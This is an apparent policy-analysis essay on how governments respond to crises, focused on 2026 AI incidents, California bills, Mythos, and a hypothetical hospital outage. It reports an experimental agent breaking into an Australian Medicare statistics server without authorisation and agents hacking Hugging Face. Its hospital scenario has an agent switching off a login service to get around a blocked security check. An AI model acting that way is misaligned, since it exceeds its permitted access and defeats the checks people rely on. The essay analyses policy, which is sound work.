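These four cases can't be used to estimate how often ready-made answers work. Even if they were a random sample with only one success, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from under 1% to about 81%. They are not a random sample, because all are American, famous and unusually well studied, and a purchase that nobody evaluated could not have been included. Successes are also hard to count, since the voting law solved one problem and worsened another.

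For a fair sample, researchers would select events by a rule that ignores the response, such as every accident or attack above a given death toll in several countries over 20 years, and would include events after which government did nothing. For each event, they would list every measure officials adopted within about two years and record whether it was a ready-made product, something built for the purpose, or a change in rules or staffing. Without the last two groups, a low success rate for products could just mean that most crisis responses fail. Packaged and custom-made solutions lasted about equally often in the management decisions Nutt studied, so the gap between them might also be small after crises.

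Researchers would also need to choose the measure of success before looking at the results, preferably based on an objective that officials wrote down at the time. They would then need a comparison group, such as places that did not buy the product or bought it later, because the worst-hit places often improve anyway, as the counties with the most uncounted votes did after 2000. To estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points, they would need about 100 purchases, and more to compare products with other policy responses.

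Few countries have had 100 disasters large enough to change national law, so the sample would have to include smaller events and decisions by states, cities and regulators. Transport accidents would be a practical starting point, because independent investigators usually publish a cause and recommendations for the most serious ones. But these accidents often have narrow physical causes, so studying them would probably make ready-made products look more effective than they are after a shooting, a terrorist attack or a failure of supervision.

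## What governments took up after the AI incidents of 2026

It is too early to measure whether the responses to the AI incidents of 2026 worked, but they already show what governments turned to and who had it ready. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and running code. During the year, several of them broke into other organisations' computers without being asked to. In April, the American developer Anthropic also announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that governments treated it as a security problem. Companies had many products to sell in response, including the models themselves. If governments usually respond to a crisis by buying what is already on the market, that pattern should appear here.

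### The Medicare breach

In June, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was for internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

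Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file there.

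OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct effects minor. But neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI's security team found it while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after other OpenAI agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. The team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August.

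On 10 September OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

These events only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, in which officials and the public learn of the harm at virtually the same time. OpenAI knew of the breach at least four weeks before the government did, and the government knew for about two weeks before Albanese told the public. In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Both sides had time to prepare their explanations, as they would not after a plane crash.

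### What Australia announced

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but would now notify affected organisations immediately and monitor training more closely. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

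Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. OpenAI's Kwon agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites.

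A duty to report and extra protection for websites are both sensible ideas, and they also suit the companies. Reporting probably costs a developer much less than limits on how it trains models, and website owners would pay for the protection.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was already leading a rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, listed only public bodies as participants, including the national signals intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute. The review was to examine reporting rules, the obligations of AI firms, criminal and other penalties, and the security of government networks. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but kept the report itself secret.

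Many of the recommendations are cautious. The third, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, with a time limit, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is for officials to explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Others cover staff training, stronger basic defences and fewer government systems that can be reached from the internet.

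Ministers went further than the reviewers on the same day. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that they promised a dedicated AI safety regulator. It would have the power to impose significant penalties on companies that breached mandatory safety and security obligations, refused independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or failed to notify the government rapidly of incidents. The rules would apply to any developer of frontier AI (the most advanced models) that wants to operate in Australia.

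None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported on 20 November that the government would consult further before drafting legislation and had not set the size of the penalties.

Officials can check whether each of these measures would have changed the event. Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner. A rule that named the right office could also have shortened the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's staff. But reporting could not have prevented the breach or helped during the eight weeks when nobody knew about it.

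Better controls in OpenAI's testing or a better-protected website might have prevented the June incident. The ministers' plan covers security throughout a model's development, and the reviewers covered government networks, so the response addresses both the cause and the delay. When reporters asked Albanese whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

### How much Australia had already planned

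The breach did not start Australia's work on AI law. On 15 July, eight weeks before OpenAI's email, Albanese announced mandatory national standards in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), and said legislation would reach parliament early the next year. He also created an Office of AI in his own department that day. SBS described the plan as a shift away from light-touch regulation.

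In presenting the July standards, Albanese spoke mainly about the land, power and water that data centres use, and about artists' control over work that companies use to train AI. He mentioned national security but did not propose a regulator for frontier developers or a duty to report incidents. The table separates the older parts of the November response from the newer ones.

| Part of the response | Position before OpenAI's email of 10 September |
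|---|---|
| National AI legislation in 2027 | Albanese had announced it in July |
| AI Safety Institute | The government had founded it in November 2025 |
| Attracting AI developers to Australia | Albanese had made it an aim in July |
| Stronger basic security in agencies | Security agencies already recommended it |
| Duty to report AI incidents | Absent from the July speech, though hacked firms already had to report |
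| Regulator with penalties for frontier developers | Absent from the July speech |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Absent from the July speech |

So the breach added a regulator, a reporting duty and a possible offence to legislation that was coming anyway. Some of these ideas may already have been in circulation, since a speech is an incomplete record of what officials were considering. By 24 September Australia was already taking part in international discussions on common standards for reporting AI safety incidents, according to the review's terms of reference. In August 2025 Good Ancestors, a policy charity with no product to sell, had also used its submission *Horizon 2* (2025) to urge the government to address AI risks in its cyber security strategy.

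Officials also had models for the new parts, and it is easy to imagine a new regulator in a country that already has a similar one. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), Australia appointed an eSafety Commissioner in 2015 to regulate online harm, and the commissioner has enforced the ban on social media accounts for under-16s since December 2025.

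Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, was concerned that AI companies calling for new rules did not know how far existing rules already applied to them, particularly on cyber security (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). If she was right, enforcing current law was another ready option, and it needed no new institution.

According to EconoTimes, the reviewers advised ministers to encourage the leading AI developers to do some of their research and safety work in the country. This recommendation suits the developers. Albanese had wanted it in July as an economic policy, and after September the review presented it as part of the answer to a security failure. Zahariadis would call this doctrinal coupling, because the policy came before the problem. There is a safety case for it, since officials may find it easier to supervise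 a company with staff in the country, but it does not follow from anything that went wrong in June.

The developers did not get everything they wanted. In July, AAP's *Labor unveils blueprint for AI* reported that Anthropic had lobbied for clarity on copyright law in exchange for a $21.6 billion investment. Albanese said the same week that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist having control, including over the price. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that, after the breach became public, policy experts expected him to keep that position.

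OpenAI also offered help, apologising and outlining support for the country's cyber defences in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company would set up an Australian task force to ward off future attacks. Microsoft had similarly supplied the remedy after its own product helped the SolarWinds hackers, but Australia's announced response does not depend on OpenAI's offer.

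### Mythos, the threat and the defence

Mythos led to a faster and less orderly response in the United States. Anthropic did not release it to the public at first, but gave early access to selected large companies, including defenders who control important software. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks used the private version to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Other organisations benefited when they installed the corrected software.

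Mythos evidently worked as a tool for finding software vulnerabilities. Mozilla said the model found 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in one Firefox release, about ten times as many as earlier AI-assisted efforts had found. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) said it found known types of flaw faster but did not discover new types. It also often failed to make progress in networks divided into segments unless an expert guided it.

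Some companies with early access warned the US government that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Officials then signalled that they might clamp down. After objections from people close to Silicon Valley, the White House issued a milder executive order in early June that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, Anthropic said the vulnerability behind the ban was common among openly available models. Even before the ban, the White House had reportedly held up Anthropic's plan to give more firms access, partly because computing power was short.

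A government that bans a product is not obviously under the seller's influence. Industry influence is more plausible in the milder order of early June, but the people who objected to stricter rules were resisting regulation, not selling a remedy. If their objections weakened the policy against the public interest, the older term "regulatory capture" would describe the result better than capture of the response.

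Australia and Britain drew opposite conclusions about whether public agencies needed such models for defence. An advisory under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, told agencies to apply established protections consistently, including the Essential Eight, a set of basic measures that the country's signals agency recommends. It said agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

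In Britain, officials used frontier AI to check the government's own code. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by the minister for AI, reported that two pilot programmes had used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. On 12 October the minister announced an "urgent extension" of the programme. He did not name a supplier, say how serious the flaws were, or compare the results with those of ordinary security tools on the same code.

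Of the national responses to these incidents, Britain's came closest to adopting a ready-made product. It doesn't look like capture, because the government tested the tool on its own systems before extending its use, which is more than American airport officials had done with an earlier explosives detector. The lack of a comparison with cheaper tools is a weakness, because it leaves open whether the Australian advice would have achieved as much.

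The usual test for capture, which considers what government would have done if the product had not existed, is also harder to apply to a product like Mythos. Without frontier models there would have been less of a threat to defend against, so removing the product removes much of the problem. A fairer comparison keeps the threat and removes only the offer to use the models for defence. Governments would then have been left with faster patching, divided networks and fewer systems exposed to the internet, which is roughly what Australia told its agencies to do.

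By November the Australian position was softening. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the government needed to be able to use the technology to find vulnerabilities before others did. In October officials had taken down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

### OpenAI's essay and four California bills

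On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, published the essay *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He called for mandatory national safety rules for the most capable models, common testing and clear rules on reporting incidents. He also wanted developers to give prompt written notice when their models break into another organisation's systems during development or evaluation.

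OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Canberra, when it was still 9 September in the United States. The company therefore published its call for prompt notice on the same day that it reported a breach its security team had recorded four weeks earlier. Lehane did not mention Australia. The coincidence is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does not count against the rule he proposed, which would have required the company to report the breach sooner.

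Lehane behaved much as Kingdon said policy entrepreneurs do, except that he announced the policy window was open, which they rarely do. He had a finished proposal, which OpenAI called a blueprint, and a list of bills that needed support. He wanted states to adopt similar rules that Congress could later turn into national law. He endorsed four bills that had passed the California legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision.

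| Bill | What it would require | Who would probably supply the service |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | Specialist assessors |
| AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors, with rules on independence and transparency | Audit firms and consultancies |
| SB 1119 | Age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | Age-check companies and auditors |
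| AB 1864 | Screening of orders by gene-synthesis firms, and by makers of desktop synthesis machines, under federal standards | The firms themselves or suppliers of screening software |

Lehane conceded that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past, and said the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. Other people had drafted the bills, and the legislature had settled the wording before he endorsed them. His endorsement therefore could not have shaped the texts, although OpenAI may have lobbied on them earlier.

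Only the two bills on assessors and auditors have much to do with what happened in Canberra. The other two address children's use of chatbots and the risk that somebody could order the genetic material for a biological weapon. Both problems are serious, but neither involves an agent breaking into a website. Lehane fairly described the four bills as parts of one safety system, but grouping them this way means that public alarm about one type of failure could help bills that address others.

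Outside assessment might not have prevented the Medicare breach either, because the agent was an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that checks before release miss risks that arise when companies use models internally. An assessor could have helped only with access to OpenAI's tests while they were running. The Australian ministers' plan to cover every stage of development fits the June incident better than a review just before release.

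SB 1119 comes closest to a requirement modelled on a seller's product. Lehane wrote that it builds on measures OpenAI had already advanced, partly through its own products, and noted the protections in ChatGPT for Teens. Kansas lawmakers had copied features from a single vendor's sales material, which shut out its rivals, but parental controls and age checks are broad functions that any chatbot maker could build or buy. OpenAI would have a head start in complying, but nothing in Lehane's account of the bill would give it a monopoly.

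Unlike a vendor, OpenAI also stands to bear much of the cost of the rules it is asking for. Lehane wanted frontier requirements to apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories and exempt start-ups, so they would not protect OpenAI from small competitors. The more plausible worry is that OpenAI could end up writing the rules for its own supervision. It is developing a framework for reporting serious incidents, which Lehane hoped would inform federal requirements, and legislators could adopt it without much change.

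SB 813 and AB 1405 would set standards for the people who check AI companies. Without standards, a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator could pick a lenient one, and outsiders would have trouble telling. But strict standards also limit the number of evaluators, and if only one or two firms qualify, the standards can create the same problem as the federal designation that several American states required for gun-detection software.

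### What is on sale

Companies and professional bodies quickly offered services. The market for monitoring AI agents is developing, and EconoTimes reported in November that Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, planned to offer agent monitoring to businesses. Such a tool could record what a company's agents do and stop some harmful actions. It would not have detected the Medicare breach unless OpenAI had been running it on its own experiments.

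OpenAI relies heavily on its own models for monitoring. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, using around 7,000 specialised chips. No outside vendor could do that without access to the company's internal data, so the largest developers still mostly build their own monitoring.

Consultancies sell advice. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, Des Viranna of Altis Consulting argued that the most important protections must be "built inside the organisation" rather than come from regulators or technology companies. This is good advice for many businesses. It also shifts attention from a developer's uncontrolled test to the readers' own management, which a consultancy can help with. The article is one example of a sales argument and does not show how many businesses were persuaded.

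Auditing is harder to find ready-made. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged in July that neither government nor independent testing organisations were ready to evaluate models at scale before release. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set capability requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate incidents. Its members would probably do some of that work, but the requirements would also be a sensible safeguard against unqualified evaluators.

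Age checks probably have the most established market of these services, because they address an older problem. Albanese said in July that more than 20 countries had adopted or were adopting age limits for social media, and platforms must estimate users' ages to comply. A law like SB 1119 would bring age-check suppliers more business, and they would not have to link their product to a rogue agent.

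Some incident-reporting software is likely to find buyers once a reporting duty begins. But Australia has not yet decided what companies must report, to whom or how quickly, so suppliers cannot design products to comply. Independent assessment has a similar problem, because the legislation would create most of the demand before much supply exists. This reverses the usual worry about ready-made products, since governments would be committing to services that few organisations can provide well.

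### Older plans, drafts and products

The main responses can be sorted by who had them ready and by what type of answer they were.

| Response | Who had it ready | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's AI legislation | The government, which added new duties after the breach | Planned law |
| Australian AI Safety Institute as assessor | The government | Public institution |
| Basic security in Australian agencies | Security agencies | Public guidance |
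| British code-hardening programme | Government cyber experts, using frontier AI | Public programme built on commercial technology |
| US voluntary review of models | Federal officials | Executive order |
| Early access to Mythos | Anthropic | Product |
| Four California bills | State legislators, with OpenAI's later support | Draft laws |

Most of the measures governments took up were public institutions, rules or drafts, many of them prepared before the incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, was already testing advanced models, and ministers were considering whether to add near-miss reporting to a cyber security bill already in the House of Lords. This supports Kingdon's view that proposals survive for years before a policy window opens, but not the stronger claim that sellers of ready-made products usually fill the response.

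Three things may explain why 2026 differed from Kansas and the post-9/11 purchases. The harm was small, so ministers were not under pressure to install something within weeks and could promise legislation for the following year. The company at fault was also the best-known supplier of the technology, so buying its products would have been an awkward response. And Australia already had an AI office, a safety institute and a planned law through which it could handle the new demands.

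The list also leaves out a lot, because reporters cover national announcements but probably would not cover a hospital or city council that bought monitoring software after reading about the Medicare breach. Purchases also tend to come after rules, and most of the rules do not exist yet. So the evidence against capture is stronger for the choice of policy than for any later spending.

Companies probably influenced the terms of regulation more than they influenced purchasing. OpenAI is drafting a reporting framework, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported a duty to report incidents before the Australian government had decided on one. That duty would have required OpenAI to tell Canberra sooner, so the companies' support does not make it a bad idea. A critic alleging regulatory capture would need to show that the companies' wording replaced a stricter rule that officials would otherwise have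 adopted. The June executive order is the first place to look, but the evidence on it is still thin.

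## What to expect after a more serious AI incident

After an AI incident that killed people or stopped an essential service for days, ministers would have far less time to respond than Australian ministers had after the Medicare breach. The earlier cases suggest five predictions about what a government would do. The predictions cover measures that it adopts within two years and keeps for at least a year, so they leave out emergency bans, which can come faster than any other measure and end as quickly, as the June ban on Mythos did.

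### Five predictions

Most of the measures adopted will already have existed as drafts or as products on sale. Officials will have only weeks, so they will probably turn to older drafts, as they did for the bank rescue, the Patriot Act and the cyber reporting law. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a set of public records for testing computer forecasts of AI policy, counts 558 AI-related bills in the six Congresses since 2015, of which 14 became law. With so many drafts, almost any new law will resemble one of them. The prediction that measures will predate the incident is therefore worth testing only if a match means the same duty on the same type of firm, or the same product.

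Governments will adopt measures they can buy and demonstrate before they change how companies develop models. A minister can pay for monitoring software from an emergency budget and show it to reporters. Rules on training need definitions, inspectors and access to developers' records, and the companies they would cover have reason to resist. The evidence from 2026 is against this prediction, since Australia promised a regulator and announced no large purchase, but the harm was small and the regulator does not exist yet.

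Officials will restate the problem to fit the measures already available, as Kansas lawmakers did with school shootings. After an AI incident, they could restate "a company tested an unsafe agent" as "organisations cannot see what agents do on their networks". The second problem may also be real, and companies sell products meant to address it.

The developer whose system failed will help supply the remedy. It will be hard to replace, as Microsoft was after SolarWinds, because usually nobody else can retrain its model or read its full records. This prediction is the least certain of the five. Public anger could rule the company out, and Australia's plan does not depend on the help OpenAI offered. There may also be no company to provide the remedy if the agent ran on a model that anyone can download.

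Governments will renew most purchases that they describe as temporary. Lock-in can make it expensive to leave a supplier, as the agencies that accepted Microsoft's free security software found, and few ministers would want to risk canceling protection just before another attack.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Most measures existed beforehand | More than half have no earlier draft or product with the same main features |
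| Purchases come before rules on development | A binding rule on how firms train or test models takes effect before government spends heavily on protective products |
| Officials restate the problem | The aims in the law or specification still cover the main causes that independent investigators found |
| The failed developer is a supplier | Two years later, the developer supplies no part of the response, paid or free |
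| Temporary purchases continue | Government drops or replaces more than half of the products when their first contracts expire |

Even if all five came true, the seller would not necessarily have captured the response, because a sensible government could follow the same path.

### Hospitals in four cities

Suppose a software firm maintains patient records for 40 hospitals in four cities. It uses an AI agent, built on a large developer's model, to install updates at night. One night a security check blocks an update, and the agent switches off the hospitals' shared login service to get around the check. The service will not restart. For six days doctors cannot open records or prescriptions, and health officials link eleven deaths to the delays.

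Investigators eventually find three causes. The software firm had given the agent full administrator rights. All 40 hospitals relied on one login service and had never rehearsed working without it. The developer had seen the model switch off safeguards during internal testing and had told nobody outside the company.

On the second day the developer sends engineers and offers every hospital in the country its agent-monitoring program, free for a year. The health minister accepts, because these engineers are probably the people best able to get the records back. In the fourth week parliament votes $200 million for "AI threat monitoring", and the health department awards contracts without competitive bidding to three firms that already sell it, including the developer. Four months later parliament passes a law requiring AI incidents to be reported, copied from a bill that failed the year before.

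Four of the predictions have now come true. Both measures were ready beforehand, the purchase came before any change to how companies develop models, the developer is a supplier, and the problem has been restated as one of "AI threat monitoring". That term covers a real weakness, the hospitals' inability to see what the agent was doing, but it leaves out the shared login service and the developer's silence about its tests. The reporting duty would not have made the developer disclose those tests either, because it covers only harm outside the company. Le and colleagues describe a further gap in such rules, under which an authority receives information but no power to make a company pause.

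When the free year ends, each hospital has to decide whether to renew the program for $200,000 a year or pay $500,000 once to return to its older tools. A hospital that plans two years ahead renews, even if it thinks the program adds nothing, because the fees come to $400,000. But a hospital that plans three years ahead leaves, because the fees come to $600,000.

The outcome could have changed at several earlier points. If an investigator with the legal power to read the developer's records had published the three causes by the fourth week, members of parliament would have found it harder to treat monitoring as the whole answer. They could also have funded a result, such as every hospital being able to treat emergency patients for three days without its network. Monitoring products could then have competed with backup systems, paper forms and practice drills.

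If most hospitals chose the same monitoring program, they would share a new point of failure. Le and colleagues describe this risk with an example in which regulators approve AI providers for a critical sector one at a time. Operators crowd towards an approved provider, and nobody checks what happens if it fails. They propose spare capacity, several providers and stress tests of the whole sector.

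Buying the program was still reasonable, whoever sold it, if it would have stopped the agent within minutes. But the government's failure to do anything about the login service would need explaining.

Public anger might not stop this purchase. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum for debating the dangers of advanced AI, considers attacks on critical infrastructure involving AI. (A "warning shot" is an event alarming enough to reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act.) The essay concludes that hostility to AI would most likely turn into demand for AI defences, at least until the damage became so bad that people stopped believing in the defences.

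### What is different about AI

Much of the evidence about an AI incident sits on the developer's computers, unlike the wreckage of a failed dam, which engineers can examine. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight," in which officials regulate what they happen to learn about and miss whatever developers conceal. The Mythos ban may have made this worse, because a company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model, and had no duty to report them, might hesitate to tell a government that could respond with a ban.

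Expertise is scarce too. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the US government's deepest source of AI knowledge, and that most other agencies sorely lack it. An agency without its own specialists will probably ask the developers what went wrong, and so get its diagnosis from firms with products to sell. Officials could instead turn to the intelligence services or the military, which have nothing to sell but favour secrecy and central control.

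AI products also go out of date within months. A monitoring program tuned to one model may miss behavior specific to the next. Le and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests before release, which cannot detect abilities that a model gains later through new tools or further training. Such rapid change could weaken the prediction about renewals, because a hospital has more reason to switch when its program is out of date. It could also strengthen the prediction if the contract includes each new version, because the buyer then never has an obvious moment to look elsewhere.

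Finally, people may never agree on the cause. A developer's records could show whether somebody used its model to design a disease, for example. But *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that the developer may not have kept those records, may prefer to hide them, or may have records of only part of the work because the culprit used several accounts and models. Cyberattacks are often easier to trace to AI. When intruders broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of their code changes showed that they were using it.

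In the hospital case, everyone might accept that an agent switched off the login service and still disagree about whose fault it was. The developer could blame the administrator rights, and the software firm could blame the model. Each explanation would be a reason to buy a different product, and a minister who cannot judge between them may buy both.

### Whether a large shock makes costly rules possible

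The opposing view is that a bad enough disaster would break this pattern. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which a large technology company sells an agent that people install in critical infrastructure or military equipment, and a group of these agents kills many people. Everybody would know who had sold the agents. Politicians would compete to condemn the company, which would at least close its AI research, and Congress would create a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before they are sold. To the objection that Congress would not give up so much economic growth, lc replied that it had effectively done so with nuclear power.

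The nuclear comparison has some merit. The Three Mile Island accident led to no statute like the Oil Pollution Act, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, which raised the industry's costs. The commission already existed and had the power to act, though. The United States has no equivalent for AI, so a costly rule would probably need a new law first. Even lc expected lobbyists to write much of that law, which fits the prediction that most measures will exist before the incident.

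The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a stronger example of a damaging response. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* recounts that a faction of Republicans had argued for removing Iraq's government since 1997. George W. Bush campaigned against such projects, and before September 11, 2001 the faction was one of several in his administration. The attacks had no connection to Iraq, but they seemed to confirm the faction's general view of the world, and eighteen months later the United States invaded. The essay suggests that an AI disaster short of human extinction could similarly empower people with an extreme plan only loosely related to what happened, and that they might carry it out badly.

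So a large shock can make expensive measures possible, but the Iraq plan was also ready beforehand, and its supporters had to restate the problem. A shock does not always lead to restraint. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the US National Science Foundation, which received $3.5 million in its first full year, although the engineer Vannevar Bush had proposed $33.5 million. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and by 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled. Governments that saw an AI disaster as a sign that they were falling behind a rival might likewise spend more on AI.

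Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that the costly rule might be bad. After Mythos, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must. The two expect that some form of government review will be necessary, but they fear that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority would reward good relations with the White House as much as safety. They also describe the opposite failure, in which officials have no tools and must accept a dangerous model. Mozilla could fix software flaws within weeks, but vaccines and stockpiles take much longer, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

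### A licensing bill one week after an attack

An appendix to *GPS-BENCH* contains a simulated version of lc's argument. Le and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, play politicians, voters, AI companies, security agencies and research laboratories. Each role had a formula for what it wanted:

*U* = α × re-election + β × party + γ × economy + δ × national security + ε × AI safety

Each role received a proposed measure and a description of the state of the world, then reported its position from −2 to +2 and how much AI mattered to it. The model then played the government, gave more weight to roles with more electoral power, and returned a probability of adoption. The value of ε is usually small. These are the results for a licence to train the most advanced models and for a lighter duty to report large training runs.

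| State of the world | Licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche issue | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| An attack on the power grid has just happened | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Unemployment is high and people blame AI | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The economy is shrinking and AI drives growth | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| An election is near | 0.18 | 0.62 |

In a separate test, Le and colleagues gave the model a real licensing bill that a governor had vetoed, along with the premise that a catastrophic AI attack had happened a week earlier. The model's estimated probability of adoption was 0.82, compared with 0.35 for what seems to be the same bill without the attack.

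At face value, these results count against the prediction that purchases come first, because a licence changes how companies develop models. But the simulation considered one measure at a time and included no vendor, so it cannot show whether a government would buy monitoring software in the fourth week and adopt the licence a year later, or buy the software and lose interest in the licence.

Le and colleagues also checked the method against 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, which they described to the model in neutral terms. The method was right about 37 (77%), including 95% of the clear cases and 66% of the hard ones. For partial or pending outcomes, they counted any probability between 0.25 and 0.75 as correct, which is a generous standard. None of the decisions followed a catastrophic AI attack, so the 77% is little help in judging how reliable the 0.82 is.

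Le and colleagues reversed the main incentive in five real cases, including the vetoed bill, to test whether the model was reasoning or only remembering what had happened. All five predictions flipped, which is some evidence of reasoning. But the model has probably read many arguments that disasters lead to regulation, so it may be repeating a common belief about politics. The ten figures in the table also take only five values, which suggests that the model was choosing between rough categories such as "unlikely" and "very likely".

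Le and colleagues describe the table's figures as "not empirical predictions" and say that the direction of the change matters more than the numbers. They also present the 48-decision check as an early version that their main benchmark has replaced. Their scenarios for 2026 to 2030 point in the opposite direction from the 0.82. After a cyber incident in those scenarios, measures that protect consumers remained feasible, while controls on the most advanced models remained hard to pass.

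Other results in the paper show that simulated politics can miss a lot. The main benchmark scores forecasts by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on adopted and on failed measures. A forecast based only on where a bill was proposed scored 0.86, while a language model that read the bill scored 0.80. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, ten roles made 270 attempts to persuade one another, and none changed its position. Real policy entrepreneurs sometimes change minds, particularly after a disaster, so a simulation in which nobody can be persuaded leaves out their main activity.

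### Whether a limited disaster would improve policy

Many people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, have hoped that a smaller disaster would come first and prompt governments to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that one would have this effect. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he pointed to COVID-19, which killed millions of people without leading governments to prepare adequately for the next biological threat.

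In the LessWrong replies to Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, so the pandemic is only one example. A contributor called LawrenceC thought governments might act on AI where they already had a template, such as paying for computing power, imposing sanctions on China or breaking up large technology companies. This again supports the prediction about existing measures, but another contributor replied that breaking up the companies would create more competitors racing to build advanced AI, which could leave each less time for safety.

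Whether a ban is possible may depend on how much people want the technology. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had limited military value, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. AI is profitable and militarily useful, so by this reasoning it would be hard to ban.

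The size of the disaster matters as well. One commenter on lc's post expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation, but thought small ones were more likely and would change little. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a disaster people survive would almost certainly involve a system much weaker than superintelligence, so the response might address only that weaker system. In the hospital case, better login services would protect patients but do nothing about more capable models. People who think the larger danger is real would see this as a problem, while others could reasonably say the response fits the event.

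Rob Bensinger, who found lc's title too confident, thought a warning shot might either speed up or slow down the arrival of dangerous AI. If one did turn failure into success, Bensinger expected it would be because the world was already close to succeeding. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that people recognise a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it could mean. Both arguments are consistent with Kingdon's view that a disaster must reinforce an existing worry.

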